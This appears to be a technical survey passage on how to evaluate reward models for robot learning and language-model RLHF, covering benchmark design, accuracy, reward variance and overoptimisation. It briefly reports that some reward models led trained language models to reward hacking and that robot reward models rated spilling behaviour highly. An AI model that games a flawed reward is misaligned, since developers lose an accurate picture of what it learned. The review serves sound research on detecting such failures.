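The most encouraging evidence comes from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), whose reward models grade a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5, based on a video of the attempt. The researchers took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured their errors on new videos, and used each version to train robots on three simulated tasks. The correlation between the accuracy of the grades and the robots' success rate was 0.83.

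This result concerns the size of the errors rather than the order of the attempts. If the attempts deserve grades from 2 to 5 and a model grades each one a point too low, its average error is 1 but its ranking is perfect. The reward models also ranged from untrained to fully trained, which makes good and bad ones easier to tell apart. The robots started from a policy trained on demonstrations, so they may have stayed closer to familiar behaviour than robots that learn from scratch.

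The reward model in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also improved both ranking and agent performance. Its rank correlation was on average 14% higher than that of earlier models, and in the applications tested, robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often with it as with the best alternative. But the models also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the robots' improvement comes from better ranking.

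A third study, *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), trained a model to estimate a robot's progress and used the estimates for potential-based shaping. After 30 minutes of training on three insertion tasks, robots succeeded 60.0% of the time with shaping, compared with 23.3% when they received only the reward for completing the task. The study set the final potential to zero, so both reward functions would have the same TAC on complete episodes from the same start. TAC is meant to ignore shaping, so it can't predict how much shaping will speed up learning.

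In simulation, Nie and colleagues compared two ways to improve a reward model. Adding labels for stalls, setbacks and recoveries within an episode helped the robots more than adding preferences between whole episodes. They explain that a judgement about a whole episode doesn't show when the robot made or lost progress. For example, a robot can complete useful steps in an attempt that fails, or drop an object and pick it up again in one that succeeds.

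The choice of test trajectories also matters in robotics. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that predicts rewards from images. The model's Kendall's tau was much better on expert trajectories than on random ones, although its training data included both. An agent that learns from scratch behaves almost at random at first, so a test on only expert trajectories would overstate how well the model guides early training.

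Reward models can also overrate behaviour that looks skilled. *Position* (2026) tested three robot reward models and found that they agreed less with human preferences as tasks required finer execution. In one video, a robot appears to make steady progress while spilling nuts outside the plate, and all the models gave it a high reward. A test that only compares successes with obvious failures would miss this fault, and training a robot on such a reward would do little to stop the spilling.

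## The same choices in tests of language-model reward models

Developers who train chatbots often use a *reward model*, a neural network that scores responses to a prompt. They fit it to human preferences between responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers test a reward model much as they test a reward function for driving. The prompt is the start state, the response is the trajectory and the score is the trajectory's return. If the language model is an agent that uses tools, the trajectory is the whole run, including the tool calls and their results.

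The evaluation set is usually a public benchmark, which fixes the responses to compare. *RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used early benchmark, pairs one better response with one worse response for each prompt. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Without ties, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a TAC of 0.6.

### Each prompt is its own start state

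Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they start from the same state. If a reward model adds 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, the best policy and the order of those responses stay the same, as with potential-based shaping. But in a comparison across prompts, the extra 5 points could lift a bad answer to that prompt above a good answer to another.

The usual training objective for reward models depends only on score differences within a prompt, so all of a prompt's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant. A benchmark that compares responses only within prompts can't detect these shifts, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* that they matter when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best examples from a large pool. They trained some reward models to match each prompt's average human rating and others without this target. The models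 without the target ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1%, against 75.3%). But when each model selected the 30% of responses it scored highest across all prompts, the responses selected by the models without the target had a mean rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

A language-model benchmark typically has hundreds or thousands of prompts with a few responses each, rather than 12 trajectories from one start. Pairs from different prompts share no responses, so they are much closer to independent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has between 767 and 1,074 pairs in each domain, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 percentage points for accuracy, or ±0.06 for TAC.

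A precise benchmark score can still be a poor predictor of how well a reward model works in RLHF. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### How many responses per prompt

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether comparing more responses to each prompt helps. They needed a known true reward, so they trained ten reward models on the same preferences, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward while the other nine were candidates.

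They used the candidates in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model generates n responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, without further training. The second was to train the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then compared the gain in true reward from using each candidate with the gain from using the true reward directly. For example, if using the true reward produced a gain of 2 and using the candidate produced a gain of 1.5, the candidate achieved 75% of the possible gain.

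With two responses per prompt, the rank correlation between accuracy and this percentage was 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five, it was 0.656 and 0.671. Five responses form ten pairs instead of one, but the correlations rose only slightly, by less than the reported uncertainty of the two-response figures (0.039 and 0.047).

Whether to add responses per prompt or add prompts depends on what is scarce. With 1,000 responses, a tester could use 500 prompts with two responses each, which gives 500 pairs, or 200 prompts with five each, which gives 2,000. Wen and colleagues found that adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the set grew.

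They also fixed the number of comparisons that a simulated, error-prone person could make. Fully ranking five responses can take seven comparisons, enough to label one pair for each of seven prompts. Under this limit, extra responses per prompt helped with best-of-n, but the benefit soon levelled off. With PPO, extra responses gave no significant advantage.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found larger gains, using mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For each of 500 problems, a language model wrote 1,024 solutions, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest from samples of increasing size. The researchers measured how far the selected solutions' scores diverged from their correctness as the samples grew, which they call the degree of overoptimisation.

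They then checked how well 16 benchmark designs predicted this measure for 14 reward models. The table shows r², the share of the variation in the measure that the benchmark score accounts for, for each of the two language models that wrote the solutions. In most of the designs, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the correct solution above every wrong one.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with MetaMATH-Mistral | r² with Llama 3 |
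|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, written by a person | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Gemma 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
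| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Going from one wrong solution to three raised r² by 0.10 and 0.14, while going from three to nine raised it by only 0.02 and 0.06. These figures are uncertain because, with 14 reward models, an r² of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.94. The differences between designs are probably more reliable than the interval suggests, because every design used the same reward models.

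How the comparisons are combined also matters. Instead of the all-or-nothing score, a test can use the share of all correct–wrong pairs that the reward model orders correctly, which is closer to TAC. Kim and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing score predicted overoptimisation better than this share did, but predicted results after PPO less well than results from best-of-n. They suggest that PPO depends more on a steady learning signal than on getting every comparison right.

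### Which responses, and from how many models

In the same table, the source of the responses matters more than their number. Three wrong solutions from different models gave an r² of 0.92 with MetaMATH-Mistral, while three versions of one solution gave 0.21. The three versions differed in length and formatting but contained the same mistake, so they added little information about whether a reward model recognises other mistakes. This strongly supports the advice to vary the source of trajectories.

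Taking all wrong solutions from one model is also risky, because a tester wouldn't know in advance whether that model was a good source. With GPT-4o's rewritten solutions as the correct ones, r² ranged from 0.18 to 0.68 depending on which single model supplied the wrong solutions, while selecting them at random from several models gave 0.82.

But varying the wrong solutions wasn't enough when people had written the correct ones. Human solutions skip steps and averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 407 for GPT-4o's rewrites, so a reward model could order many pairs by length or style without recognising the mistake. With wrong solutions from random models, rewriting the correct solutions raised r² from 0.25 to 0.82. The two responses in a pair should therefore differ only in what makes one better, and the full set of pairs should contain many kinds of mistake.

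The researchers also tested a design with three correct and three wrong responses from varied models in coding and safety, using nine reward models. In coding, this design predicted best-of-n results better than the RewardBench and RM-Bench benchmarks did. In safety, the rank correlation was above 0.6, but r² was not significant.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses many sources. It has 1,865 prompts, with responses from 20 models and some from people. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to do well because its developers trained it on similar questions.

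One part of the benchmark contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among correct ones. A model that gives "red" 5, "green" 4.5 and a wrong answer 1 passes. TAC would count "red" and "green" as a one-sided tie, however small the difference between their scores.

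Malik and colleagues tested what the benchmark predicts by using 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores and task results had a correlation of 0.87. A benchmark built from a mixture of models' responses can therefore predict how well a reward model chooses among one model's responses.

### Pairs of agent trajectories

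*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark that most resembles the tests in earlier sections. It is built for agents that use tools and has 1,171 pairs of complete runs. Both runs in a pair have the same user requests and tools. Some pairs test whether an agent plans a complex task well or recovers from errors, and others test whether it refuses a dangerous request or recognises that its tools cannot help.

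The researchers made the pairs as follows:

1. They ran several language models on each task, varying the instructions and the amount of randomness. Unedited runs make up 70% of the trajectories.
2. They added faults to other runs. Fixed rules produced 8% of the trajectories, for example by changing a budget or making the agent repeat a failed call. Language models edited another 22%.
3. Three language models that had not produced any of the runs graded each one from 1 to 5. The researchers took the median grade and discarded runs that remained ambiguous after a further review.
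4. They paired a run with a high grade with a worse run. Some pairs have grades one point apart, and others have a larger gap.
5. Another language model compared the two runs directly, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which it agreed with the grades.

A language model creates each edited run by taking one of the best runs and adding a single flaw to the agent's messages, such as ignoring a change to the user's request. The tool calls and results stay the same. The original and edited runs therefore differ by only one flaw, but an agent might never produce exactly that edited run. The unedited runs show which mistakes agents make in practice.

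The researchers also tried to match the lengths of the two runs in each pair. They mostly succeeded, but in the safety pairs the better run averages 1,219 tokens and the worse one 2,233. Two people independently judged 291 pairs, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across task types.

The best evaluator, the language model Qwen-Plus, had an average accuracy of 70.0% across the benchmark's seven parts, and four others were within one percentage point of it. The average has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, largely because some parts are small, so the benchmark can't reliably order these five. The safety part has only 51 pairs, so an accuracy of 50% there has a margin of error of about 14 points.

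A separate test supports the broader order. An agent based on Qwen3-32B produced four runs for each task in a benchmark of tool use, and five evaluators each picked one run per task. Random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect choice would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, almost half of the possible gain over random choice, while an evaluator that was close to guessing on Plan-RewardBench reached 49.4. As with RewardBench 2, an evaluator's results on pairs from several models predicted how well it would choose among one model's outputs.

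Other benchmarks of agent trajectories use different labels or have a different purpose. *CUARewardBench* (2025) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. The reward model judges whether each run succeeded and whether each step was correct, but does not compare runs. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) uses preferences between trajectories to compare agents rather than reward models, but it includes a check that other tests could adopt. For each task, it takes two random runs by the same model and treats them as if they came from different models. If a measure often finds a difference between these supposed models, it is reflecting random variation rather than quality.

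### Responses from the model that will be trained

Testing on responses from mixed sources works less well when the reward model will be used to train a language model. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 of their reward models in separate runs. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similar results, close to the 60.3 of a version trained on the same preferences without a separate reward model.

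Some of the best reward models on the benchmark did much worse when used in training. These had started from a different version of the language model than the one being trained, or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the reward model itself.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* how the choice of responses can mislead a tester. They trained five reward models for the same language model, Pythia-2.8B. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from Pythia itself (*on-policy* pairs) rather than from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences.

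| On-policy training pairs | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A tester who used UltraFeedback would rank first the reward model that was least accurate on Pythia's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one worked poorly for training the language model and tended to cause reward hacking.

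*Reward variance*, in the last column, measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores for the responses the language model is likely to give. A reward model could order all responses correctly but give scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 to the likely ones and give 0 and 1 only to responses that almost never occur. Its TAC would be 1, but the language model would learn slowly because its responses all earn nearly the same reward. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher.

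They also trained Pythia on a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.111, and the true reward rose more slowly than with less accurate models. Across these six reward models, the rank correlation with the gain in true reward after one round of training was 0.71 for variance, 0.20 for on-policy accuracy and −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. Six models is a small sample, and the artificial, perfectly accurate one lowers the correlations for accuracy. Still, variance is easy to add to a test because calculating it requires only the reward model's scores for the language model's responses, not human labels.

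Variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so one ranking of reward models can't suit every language model. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several language models, and which one was best depended on the language model. For best-of-n, by contrast, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

The experiments of Wen and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. They built each test set from the responses of a single model. One of these models was Llama 3 8B, which they later optimised. For PPO, accuracy on Llama's responses had a rank correlation of 0.648 with the results, slightly above the 0.610 for RewardBench's mixed responses. For best-of-n, the correlation was lower for Llama's responses (0.644) than for RewardBench's (0.753). They concluded that sampling from the model being trained may be unnecessary.

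The difference probably comes from the candidate reward models. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on the same responses with different numbers of wrong labels, so a bad one is likely to be bad on any response. Razin and colleagues trained theirs on different responses, so each was good at judging a different kind. Sampling from the language model being trained therefore matters most when the candidates have different training data or start from different models, as public reward models usually do.

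A similar problem affects the data used to monitor a reward model's training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models that learned from another model's responses improved on validation data of the same kind, but this did not improve results on the final tasks.

Even the language model's own responses may not be enough if they all come from before training. Wen and colleagues found that pairs of high-quality and middling responses were best for predicting PPO results, while pairs of middling and poor responses were best for predicting best-of-n results. They explain that PPO pushes the language model further towards high-reward responses, so mistakes among the best responses matter more.

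Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which mistakes matter in training. They prove, for a simplified language model, that a wrong score for a response has little effect if the response's initial probability is low enough. The threshold falls exponentially as training gets longer. An undeservedly low score can even help, by stopping the language model from settling on a mediocre response that is common at first. TAC would count that score as an error. The researchers also developed versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

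Testers can make the sample more like what training will produce without doing any training. They can have the language model write, say, 64 responses to each prompt, and ask a person to compare each candidate reward model's highest-scoring response. With two candidates, this takes at most one comparison per prompt. Kim and colleagues' overoptimisation measure works in a similar way, and it predicted results after PPO with an r² above 0.7. It required each reward model to score more than 500,000 solutions, but only the correctness of the highest-scoring ones affects the result. A sample this small will usually miss a response that the language model gives once in 10,000 attempts, even if the reward model scores it highly enough for long training to make it common.
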